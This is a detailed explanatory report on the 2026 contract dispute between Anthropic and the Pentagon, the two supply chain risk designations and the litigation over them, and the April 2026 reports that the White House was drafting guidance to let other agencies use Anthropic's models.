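# The White House's April 2026 draft guidance on getting around Anthropic's supply chain risk designation

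## The contract dispute behind the designation

In late April 2026, Axios's *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House was drafting guidance to let federal agencies get around the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic, an American AI company. Agencies could then adopt the company's newest models, including Mythos Preview, which has strong cybersecurity abilities. Reuters said in *White House drafts guidance to bypass Anthropic's risk flag* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the story, but GovExec's *White House is drafting plans to permit federal Anthropic use* (2026) gave a similar account from an industry source.

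A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that buying from a supplier endangers government systems, and it lets an agency exclude that supplier. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) designated Anthropic twice in March 2026, under two different laws. President Trump had separately told every federal agency on February 27 to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic sued. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the first designation in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

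By the time of the April report, the White House and Anthropic were talking again. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, earlier that month. Officials were also considering whether to walk back an Office of Management and Budget (OMB) directive against using Anthropic. OMB is the White House office that tells agencies how to buy and use technology.

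All of this began as an argument over the wording of a contract.

### Claude in the Pentagon's systems

Amodei and other former leaders of OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Its main product, Claude, is a large language model, a system that learns patterns from huge amounts of text and uses them to answer questions, write and, when given software tools, carry out tasks. American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using a set of models called Claude Gov. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) says the company built them only for agencies working in classified environments.

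The Pentagon got Anthropic's models through the company's partners, notably the data analytics company Palantir. *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud* (CBS News) reported that Claude was the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks as of February 2026. The Pentagon's security agency had spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it for Top Secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, one of the awards to leading AI companies it announced that month (CDAO, 2025).

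Anthropic's usage policy, the terms a customer accepts along with the model, was looser for the Pentagon than for the public. By January 2026, for example, it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The California district court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two restrictions and no direct view of what the Pentagon did with the model. The court listed these facts as undisputed in the same order that ruled against the government on most of the case.

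### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon started discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform through which the Pentagon wanted to give its three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a new term that would open Claude "for all lawful uses" to the department and to any company working for it, directly or further down the chain. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but insisted on keeping two. From December 4 until March 4, Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering and its chief technology officer.

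The demand became general policy partway through these talks. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth signed the Department of War's AI strategy memorandum (2026), which gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also told his commanders that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't always reliably do what people intend. After that, a concession to Anthropic would have been an exception to department-wide policy.

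Anthropic had a different reason for each restriction. It wanted the one on surveillance because it thought the law permitted too much. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei pointed out that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but a capable model can combine them into a picture of a person's whole life, and can do this for everyone at once. A promise to stay within the law would therefore still allow much of what Anthropic wanted to rule out. In the emails, Amodei also raised a technical concern that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

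Amodei opposed using current models in fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved, because he thought the models made too many mistakes. He called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and allowed that fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defense. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, took much the same view. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) quotes him calling the company's limits "reasonable" and language models "not ready for prime time in national security settings". If Amodei was right about the reasons for the restrictions, the one on weapons could end as the models improved, but the one on surveillance would have to stay until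 Congress acted.

### The Pentagon's case

Michael replied that both uses were already ruled out. He told CBS News that federal law restricts the military from surveilling Americans and that Pentagon policy has governed autonomous weapons for years. He had offered to acknowledge those laws and policies in writing, and had invited Anthropic to join the Pentagon's AI ethics board. DW reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said publicly that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

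Michael gave two reasons for not writing the two bans into the contract. The first was that China was developing military AI, and he said the Pentagon would never promise a company in writing that it would not be able to defend itself in the future. The second was that "you can't put the rules and the policies of the United States military" in one private company's hands. He said the military would be responsible if it misused the technology.

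Michael also had a practical objection. Anthropic was prepared to consider exceptions to its restrictions, but he thought a system of exceptions could not work in a war. He told Pirate Wires, a technology news outlet, that he could not foresee every exception that a department of three million people might need. Semafor's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* quotes another Pentagon official: "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." In a court declaration, Michael described a December 4 meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to go past one of the limits. That meeting is the only basis he gave for his later charge that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. The California district court found no evidence that the company had sought any control beyond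 the usage policy itself.

Michael traced his own alarm to the American raid in Venezuela in early January that captured Nicolás Maduro. He said in a podcast interview, reported by Fortune (2026), that Anthropic asked Palantir after the raid about the use of its AI in it. The court order appears to describe the same episode, though it does not name the operation. In its account, an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude in conversation with a Pentagon software vendor. The government's evidence did not show whether the question was about ethics, legality or Claude's ability to do the task, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

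Some of the dispute may have been over definitions. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggested that the two sides could mean different things by "autonomous" and "surveillance". If buying and analysing the data in Amodei's example is legal, Michael could truthfully say that the Pentagon does no unlawful surveillance, and Amodei could truthfully say that the "all lawful uses" term permits what he feared.

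The Pentagon's argument has defenders outside government. After the August ruling, Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that commanders cannot be sure what they can rely on if a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical system. This is a strong reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker one to treat Anthropic as a security threat. Anthropic never contested the Pentagon's right to switch suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the handover.

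### The ultimatum and the posts of February 27

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He said nothing about the models being unsafe or open to tampering. But he said the Pentagon had other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it.

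He then set a deadline of 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27 (5:01, according to CBS News). If Anthropic had not accepted "all lawful uses" by then, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might declare Anthropic essential under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, and compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

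Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request. He called the two threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as indispensable to it. The Pentagon had sent new contract language overnight, but Anthropic said it made "virtually no progress" and included legal wording that would let the military set the safeguards aside at will. Michael accused Amodei of having a "God complex" (Lazarus, *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official leading the war*, 2026).

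At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology" and that the government "will not do business with them again". Agencies "like the Department of War" would have six months to phase out the technology. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that had tried to force the military to obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out.

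A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wrote that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also announced that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense. He called the decision final and said Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months.

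Trump's post ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and did not mention supply chain risk. Hegseth issued the designation in his own post, which he addressed to the Pentagon. Withdrawing either one would not by itself have withdrawn the other, which is a large part of why the April draft guidance is hard to interpret.

The talks continued after the designation. On March 2 Michael wrote the memorandum justifying it, in which he said that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms that would constrain the Pentagon more than the law does, and again as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." The California district court found this email difficult to reconcile with the memorandum. An official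 who believed that a company might sabotage military systems would have little reason to finish a contract with it.

### What OpenAI and Google signed

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the evening that Anthropic lost its place there. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes part of the agreement, which lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", the wording that Anthropic had rejected. But OpenAI says the deal respects Anthropic's two limits, plus a third on high-stakes automated decisions.

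How far that is true depends on the contract's wording. The weapons clause bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This is narrower than a flat ban because it applies only where another rule already requires human control, and the Pentagon writes some of those rules. OpenAI replies that the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force at signing. The company also relies on safeguards outside the wording: it provides its models only through the cloud and not on devices in the field, runs its own safety filters, and keeps security-cleared staff involved. As details came out that weekend, Transformer's article *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claim about surveillance "misleading at best".

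On March 2 OpenAI announced an addition to its Pentagon contract that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data. The addition covers nearly the same gap that Amodei had complained of, and the Pentagon agreed to it within days of punishing Anthropic. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave some leeway. The Intercept (2026) objected a few days later that the public had little evidence for any of this beyond the company's word. OpenAI opposed Anthropic's designation and asked the Pentagon to offer all AI companies the same terms.

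Google followed with its own Pentagon deal on April 27, the day before news of the draft guidance broke. The Washington Examiner reports in *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) that the contract allows "any lawful government purpose". PYMNTS quotes a clause saying the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". It also reports a clause that gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. A Google spokesperson confirmed the amended contract to Bloomberg, in *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), but did not confirm those clauses. Elon Musk's company xAI also had an agreement for classified work.

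The Pentagon had three other suppliers by the end of April and was still using Claude. A source told Axios that it was using Claude under the old terms of service, which both sides considered too restrictive, and without the latest model updates.

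## What was reported in April 2026, and on whose word

The source who described those old terms was one of several unnamed people behind Axios's April 28 story. Axios quoted no document and gave no date by which the White House would issue anything. Its claims were about work in progress, and the more specific claims had thinner sourcing.

### The guidance and the executive action

Axios cited "sources familiar with the matter", without saying how many, for its main claim, about guidance to "get around" the designation. That week an industry source said much the same to Nextgov/FCW, a federal technology news outlet whose story GovExec carried. Reuters could not verify Axios's claim.

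There was one confirmation, and it may not have been independent. Axios reported that the White House was bringing companies in that same week to go over its plans. One person at those meetings could have talked to both outlets, or two people from the same meeting could each have talked to one. They would have known what officials showed them, but not necessarily whether the president meant to approve the guidance.

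The claim is also slightly odd, because a California judge had blocked Trump's stop-use order in March. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) had reported on April 16 that Anthropic could do business with the whole government except the Pentagon while the case continued. The Treasury, for example, probably needed a way around the designation less than it needed access to Mythos Preview and a clear signal that the White House would not object.

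Two sources told Axios that a draft executive action could, among other steps on the government's use of AI, give the administration a way to ease its fight with Anthropic. One source described the White House's efforts as a way to "save face and bring em back in". GovExec cited a second person, besides its industry source, who said the administration was drafting an executive order on AI that could partly address how the government used Anthropic's tools. The claim about an executive action has better support than the one about guidance, but it is vaguer, since neither outlet reported what the text would do about Anthropic and both said only what it "could" do.

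Later reporting leaves little doubt that the administration was drafting AI policies that spring, but it is less clear which drafts Axios's sources meant. On April 30 Bloomberg described a draft memorandum on how national security agencies should use AI, in a story ThePrint also ran as *White House AI memo hits issues driving Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (2026). In early May the New York Times reported that the administration was considering an executive order to create a working group on AI. Around the same time, Nextgov/FCW's *White House weighs reining in contractors' control over how agencies use AI* (2026) reported, citing two sources, that draft policy documents were passing between the Pentagon and other parts of the administration. Some of their language would establish that the government, not the vendor, decides how to use technology it has bought.

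That was the Pentagon's position in the February dispute. If it came from the same text that Axios's sources described as a way to bring Anthropic back, Anthropic would have been returning on terms close to those it had refused. Nextgov/FCW could not determine whether the contracting language was part of the working group order or a separate initiative.

### The meetings with companies

Axios also reported that the White House was convening companies from various sectors that week to inform the possible executive action and work out best practices for deploying Mythos. It said the meetings included "table reads" of possible guidance, which presumably meant that officials went through draft wording with the companies. Axios gave no source for these claims.

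Even so, later accounts support most of it. On May 1, Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that technology and cybersecurity companies and trade groups had been taking part, citing people familiar with that week's meetings. According to Bloomberg Law's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026), the New York Times reported that White House officials had met executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the same week and told them about some of the plans under consideration.

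The most detailed account came from Politico a month later, and TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) summarises it. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the president, started working with the major AI companies at the end of April. Over the following weeks it met them individually and jointly, and they gave feedback on the wording and said what they could not accept. The office's lawyers asked industry representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements at the start, which may help explain why so few people talked and none gave their names.

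This sounds a lot like a table read, but the text in Politico's account was an executive order to give the government a voluntary early look at new models. Trump dropped that order on May 21. Whether agencies may use Anthropic's products is a different subject, although one order could have covered both.

### OMB's directive and the Barbaccia email

According to Axios, the guidance in those table reads "could walk back" OMB's directive against using Anthropic in the government. This is the weakest of the claims, because Axios gave no separate source for it and neither GovExec nor Bloomberg repeated it that week. Eleven days earlier, OMB had also denied on the record that it was doing this.

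OMB's denial was a response to press coverage of an email. On April 14 Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, who works at OMB, wrote to technology and cybersecurity chiefs at the Cabinet departments, including the Pentagon, under the subject line "Mythos Model Access". He told them that OMB was working with AI companies and the intelligence community on safeguards "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". He promised more information "in the coming weeks" but did not promise access or give a timetable for it. Bloomberg obtained the email, and its story, which the Miami Herald ran as *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*, went further than Barbaccia's "potentially" by opening with the statement that the government was preparing to make a version of the model available to major agencies.

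On April 17, an OMB spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that no policy had changed and that "there is no OMB policy process happening on this issue" (*OMB's examination of Mythos is 'not giving access to anything to agencies'*).

The email and the denial can be reconciled. According to Axios, agencies had been asking whether they could use Mythos, and OMB replied that it was looking into the matter. Officials can study a model and tell agencies to wait without changing any policy. The denial doesn't refute the Axios report either. The table reads came a week and a half later, and if the cyber director's office was running them, OMB's spokesperson could have been accurate about OMB. But the denial does mean that any move to withdraw the directive was either very new on April 28 or happening outside the office that had issued it.

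Barbaccia was speaking at a conference on the day the Axios story came out. He told CyberScoop that no federal agency had deployed Mythos yet, that he had seen only evaluations and benchmark tests, and that the cyber director's office was coordinating the government's approach (*Federal CIO cautious on Anthropic's Mythos despite planned rollout*, 2026). Axios reported the same day that the National Security Agency was already using the model. Perhaps Barbaccia meant only civilian agencies, or did not count testing as deployment.

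### The April 17 meeting and Trump's remarks

Amodei visited the White House on the same Friday that OMB issued its denial. Both sides publicly confirmed the meeting, so it is some of the firmest evidence from the weeks before the report. The White House called it "introductory" and "productive and constructive", and said it would hold similar discussions with other AI companies. Anthropic said the talks covered cybersecurity, AI safety and America's lead in AI. Neither statement mentioned the designation.

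Anonymous sources gave more detail. A source familiar with the negotiations told Axios that both sides had gone in wanting to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from Anthropic's dealings with the rest of the government. The source expected the next steps to be about how other departments would engage with Mythos Preview. The day before the meeting, an administration official had said there was progress with the White House but none with the Pentagon. So about ten days before the April 28 report, people close to the talks were already describing the approach it reported, which was to leave the Pentagon dispute alone and open a path for the rest of the government.

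Other details from that week make the thaw look less settled. One official complained to Axios that Anthropic was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government", and said it was working. A White House official told Boak and O'Brien (2026), in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, that any new technology the government might use would first need a period of technical evaluation. Anthropic had also hired Ballard, a lobbying firm where Wiles had worked for years, specifically for advocacy on Pentagon procurement, according to public filings cited in Gold and Treene's *CEO of blacklisted Anthropic and White House hold 'productive' discussions on AI*. Asked about the meeting, Trump told reporters "I have no idea", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026).

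Trump called in to CNBC on April 21. Andrew Ross Sorkin, one of the hosts, asked him how he reconciled the designation with reports that parts of the government were using Claude. Trump said that Anthropic had "started telling our military how to operate" and leaned to the radical left. But he also said that its people had come to the White House, adding, "I think they're shaping up", and that they could "be of great use".

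Sorkin then asked whether a deal would let the Pentagon use Anthropic again. Reuters quotes Trump's reply as "It's possible. We want the smartest people." The transcript that Senate Democrats put online, *TRANSCRIPT* (2026), has only the second sentence, after which Trump says that "we replaced Anthropic with somebody else" and praises OpenAI's Sam Altman. In both versions Trump was friendly but committed to nothing. Eight weeks earlier, he had written that the government would never do business with the company again, so officials who wanted to draft a way to resume working with Anthropic could reasonably have taken his reply as permission.

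### The White House's reply

Asked about the April 28 story, the White House said it "continues to proactively engage across government and industry", including with leading AI labs. It added that "any policy announcement will come directly from the President" and that anything else was "pure speculation". Anthropic declined to comment to Axios and Reuters.

The White House's reply largely reused earlier statements, so it would be a mistake to read it as a denial or a hint. Much of the first part repeats what an official had told CNN on the day of Amodei's visit. The sentence about the president is a stock answer. The White House had used it on March 9, when Axios reported that the White House was preparing an executive order with the opposite aim, to remove Anthropic's AI from the government. It used the same answer in May when asked about the working group and the contracting language.

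A source in the March story said the order could come within the week, but by May 1 Axios was describing it as something the White House had considered "at one point". The March and April stories could still both have been right about what officials were drafting. White House staff write plenty of orders that presidents never sign, and here they seem to have gone from preparing to expel Anthropic to preparing to readmit it in about seven weeks.

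Some officials told Bloomberg that the national security memorandum, a separate document from the draft guidance, could give the Pentagon political cover to back down quietly, because it urged agencies to use several AI suppliers. In the version of the story that ThePrint carried, a senior White House official disagreed, speaking anonymously. The official said the aim was to bring in other suppliers quickly, so that the military would have what it needed "when" Anthropic was removed from government systems. Asked for the White House's position on the company, the official pointed to Trump's February post ordering agencies to stop using it.

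This is the strongest evidence against the Axios account, and it came only two days later. But the memorandum dealt with defense and intelligence agencies, so the official could have been right about it while colleagues worked on something else for the Treasury and the Department of Energy. The same official said the administration wanted to work with all American companies in the long term. The Star's *Trump signs AI memo addressing issues in Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (2026) reported that Trump signed the memorandum in June.

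The Wall Street Journal reported on April 29 that the White House was opposing Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos access to 120 companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). This is another apparently contrary sign, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because an administration can want a model for its own agencies and also want few others to have it. The Journal gave a shortage of computing power as a reason for the opposition. Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint.

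The evidence makes it very likely that White House officials were taking companies through draft policies on advanced AI in late April, and that some of the people involved hoped to use them to bring Anthropic back. It is fairly likely that one draft dealt specifically with how agencies could get around the designation, though this depends on Axios's unnamed sources and one person in industry. Nothing published at the time shows that Trump had approved such a text or that OMB had decided to withdraw its directive. Axios wrote on May 1 that the talks were in flux and that no draft guidance was final. In June, federal technology officials were still complaining that they had no clear direction on Mythos, according to Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026).

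### What the plan would have left open

Axios reported that it was unclear whether the plan would resolve the fight with the Pentagon or simply make it easier for other agencies to work with Anthropic. Jessica Tillipman, a government procurement law specialist at George Washington University, described something closer to the second possibility. She told Axios that agencies seek such exceptions to avoid being tied to the outcome of what she called "effectively a failed negotiation by the Pentagon".

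Multiple sources told Axios that key people at the Pentagon were unwilling to compromise, while others in the dispute thought the fight was counterproductive and wanted a way out. There is on-the-record evidence for both camps. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency and now sits on OpenAI's board, told reporters shortly before the story appeared that he did not think it was accurate to call Anthropic a supply chain risk. Two days after it appeared, Hegseth told Congress that the company was "run by an ideological lunatic".

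Some people at the Pentagon and at Anthropic expected the department to lift the designation eventually. Axios noted that the original disagreement over contract terms would remain even then, and one source thought the two sides could end up back in contentious negotiations. Michael later told the Politico Security Summit that Mythos was a "national security moment" and that the Pentagon would not have Anthropic as a vendor, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CTO says Anthropic won't be DOD vendor*.

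## The two laws behind the designation and whom they bind

The Pentagon could have stopped buying from Anthropic without designating it. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), lists the ordinary powers of any agency: ending a contract when that suits the government, refusing new contracts to a company it considers unfit, and negotiating with a main contractor to drop a subcontractor. The two supply chain laws go further by letting an agency order its contractors to keep a supplier out of their work for the agency. That mattered here because the Pentagon got Claude through other companies, such as Palantir.

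### What the two laws allow

Congress passed the older law in 2010, worried that a global technology industry had left military networks open to attack. Its current text appears in the U.S. Code as Section 3252, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*. Congress added the newer law, Section 4713, *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, through the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It had in mind the Russian software company Kaspersky and the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE.

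| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | The Secretaries of Defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force | The head of any executive agency |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What it covers | National security systems, and technology bought for them | Almost any information technology, including cloud services |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two, plus which purchases the exclusion covers |
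| Supplier's chance to respond | None in the statute | 30 days before the decision, or afterwards in an urgent case |
| Congress | Notice to the defense committees, and to the intelligence committees for intelligence systems | Notice to a longer list of committees and to party leaders, plus an annual report |
| Court review | Ordinary federal courts, with a possible bar if the Pentagon keeps its reasons secret | The D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |

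Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" could sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it "or otherwise subvert" it in order to spy on, disrupt or degrade it. The law does not define "adversary", but the Pentagon's 2012 instructions for carrying it out referred to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". That description is an odd fit for Anthropic, which has a Top Secret clearance.

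Section 4713 defines supply chain risk as the danger that "any person" could sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, take data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it. The rest of the definition follows the older law so closely that the change from "an adversary" to "any person" looks deliberate. Anthropic argues that the newer law is still about covert, hostile acts, and words like "sabotage" and "maliciously" support that. But "otherwise manipulate" is vaguer than the older law's "otherwise subvert". A supplier that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks is arguably manipulating how the product works, but it would be harder to call that subversion. The Pentagon's case was therefore easier to make under Section 4713 than under the older law.

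The laws also differ in which technology they cover. Section 3252 covers national security systems and the technology that goes into them. A system qualifies if agencies or their contractors use it for intelligence, cryptography, commanding forces or operating weapons, if it is critical to a military or intelligence mission, or if the government keeps it classified. Section 4713 covers nearly everything with a computer in it, so the Pentagon could use it to keep Claude off an ordinary office network. Both laws apply mainly to purchases that already take supply chain risk into account, for example as a factor in choosing the supplier or in a contract clause.

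Section 4713 requires more of the agency in return. Its chief acquisition and information officers must jointly recommend action, and the agency must tell the supplier why, as far as security allows, and consider any reply. If the agency head finds an urgent national security interest, he can decide before hearing from the supplier. He must act within 60 days of the decision, tell Congress within seven days of acting, and complete the postponed steps as soon as practicable. The agency head must also review every determination annually.

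Until December 2024, Section 3252 required the Secretary to have a joint recommendation from two senior officials, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence and security. Congress then replaced these checks with a duty to consult "procurement or other relevant officials". The Pentagon had not updated its own regulation, which in 2026 still required both the recommendation and the assessment.

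The rules on going to court explain why Anthropic had to sue twice. A supplier can challenge an exclusion under Section 4713 only in the D.C. Circuit, and Anthropic filed its petition there on March 9, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). Section 3252 does not name a court, so the company challenged that designation in the federal district court in California the same day, along with Trump's stop-use order and Hegseth's post. Section 3252 also bars review when the Pentagon has limited disclosure of its reasons. Lawfare argued that this bar might protect only the decision to keep the reasons secret, and that Anthropic had several ways around it anyway. Relying on the bar would have been awkward for the Pentagon, because it ended up putting its whole record on the California court's public docket.

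### From Michael's memorandum to the removal order

Michael gave the written justification for the designation in a four-page memorandum on March 2, one business day after Hegseth's post. Michael's office handles research and engineering, not intelligence. He later told the California district court that his office had taken over supply chain assessments for AI after reorganizations in 2025.

Michael began from the claim that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He wrote that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

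He then argued that in the contract dispute Anthropic was trying to "grant itself an operational veto" by insisting on restrictions tighter than the law's, and that this met Section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. The rest of the memorandum consisted of complaints about the company's behavior during the dispute.

The technical argument is weak for copies of Claude that the Pentagon already has. Anthropic gave the California court evidence, which the government did not rebut, that an installed model does not change by itself and that the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. An update means replacing the whole model, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test the replacement before approving it. The argument is stronger for future models, since testing could miss a flaw that someone had planted, and the government's lawyers later narrowed their argument to that risk.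 But the same risk applies to every AI company the Pentagon buys from. In the memorandum, Michael's distrust of Anthropic set it apart from the others, and that distrust came mostly from the negotiations and the publicity around them.

On March 3 Hegseth signed a determination under each law. For Section 3252 he had a joint recommendation from the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment and the Pentagon's chief information officer, with Michael's memorandum attached. He sent identical letters to six congressional committees, in which he stated that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available but did not identify the ones he had considered. For Section 4713 he used the urgent procedure, which let him skip the 30 days' notice. Anthropic disputed the urgency, pointing out that the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months.

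Two letters dated March 3 reached Anthropic on March 4. In the one under Section 3252, Hegseth wrote that using Anthropic's products in the Pentagon's national security systems presented a supply chain risk, and he gave the company 30 days to appeal. In the broader letter, under Section 4713, he announced that he was taking "all" the exclusion measures the law allows, in "all" the purchases it covers, for "all" of Anthropic's products and services. Both took effect immediately. Neither letter included its reasoning. Anthropic first saw Michael's memorandum after it had sued, and it received the Section 4713 determination on March 19.

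The letters were much narrower than Hegseth's post of February 27, which had told every military contractor to end all business with Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's note for contractors, found that both letters applied only to Pentagon procurements and did not restrict contractors' commercial dealings with the company. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute supported the wider ban, but the California court noted in August that Hegseth still had not withdrawn it.

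The last document is a memorandum implementing the designation. In it, the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department's leadership to remove Anthropic's products from all of its systems and networks within 180 days, and from the lists and marketplaces its buyers use. He also told them to write the restriction "into all current and future contracts". The California court dates the memorandum to March 5, and Anthropic's brief dates it to March 6, but both quote that phrase, so they almost certainly mean the same document. Depending on which date is correct, the deadline fell on September 1 or 2.

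The removal memorandum covered far more than national security systems, so Section 3252 alone could not have supported all of it. The Pentagon could take Claude off its own office computers without a special law, but it needed one to make contractors stop using Claude on routine Pentagon work, and only Section 4713 was broad enough for that. This is largely why the second designation mattered more. By April 8, when the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that designation, the Pentagon had canceled its contracts with Anthropic, started removing Claude and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor on Pentagon work.

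Even under the urgent procedure, the Pentagon had to give Anthropic some form of hearing. The docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse shows that Anthropic had received a decision on reconsideration by June 4. The decision evidently did not satisfy Anthropic, since the court combined a second petition with the first later that month.

### Whether other agencies had to follow

The designation did not legally prevent other agencies from using Anthropic, although Axios's phrase about getting "around" it suggests that it did. Only the four defense secretaries can use Section 3252, and the California court noted that nothing in it lets them exclude a company from serving other agencies. Any agency head can use Section 4713, but each acts on the advice of the agency's own officers, and Hegseth's notice covered only Pentagon purchases.

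Another part of the 2018 Act, the U.S. Code's *Requirements for executive agencies*, supports the same reading. It makes each agency head responsible for assessing the supply chain risk of what the agency buys, and for "avoiding, mitigating, accepting, or transferring that risk" in line with common standards. The Treasury secretary could have disagreed with Michael's memorandum and bought Claude anyway. The D.C. Circuit's judges seem to have assumed that other agencies had this choice when they wrote in April that Anthropic's losses could grow "if other federal agencies follow the Department's lead".

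The government does have a way to bind everyone. Under the U.S. Code's *Functions and authorities* (41 U.S.C. § 1323), a body called the Federal Acquisition Security Council can recommend two kinds of order. An exclusion order keeps a supplier out of agencies' purchases, and a removal order takes its products off their systems. The council first has to notify the supplier, which gets 30 days to object. Then three officials decide, each for a different part of the government:

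- the Secretary of Homeland Security, for civilian agencies;
- the Secretary of Defense, for the Pentagon and for most national security systems;
- the Director of National Intelligence, for the intelligence agencies and the most tightly restricted intelligence systems.

Agencies must comply with any order that covers them. GSA runs the catalogues through which agencies buy software. If all three officials issue orders that together exclude a supplier from the whole government, GSA helps remove that supplier from the catalogues.

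The Pentagon has a seat on the council, so Hegseth could have used his designation to start this process, but he could not have finished it alone. An OMB official chairs the council, so the White House would have been involved from the start, and only Homeland Security could have bound the civilian agencies as a whole. Outside the Pentagon, Hegseth's order could have covered only national security systems, such as a classified network at the Department of Energy, and it would have needed the council's recommendation.

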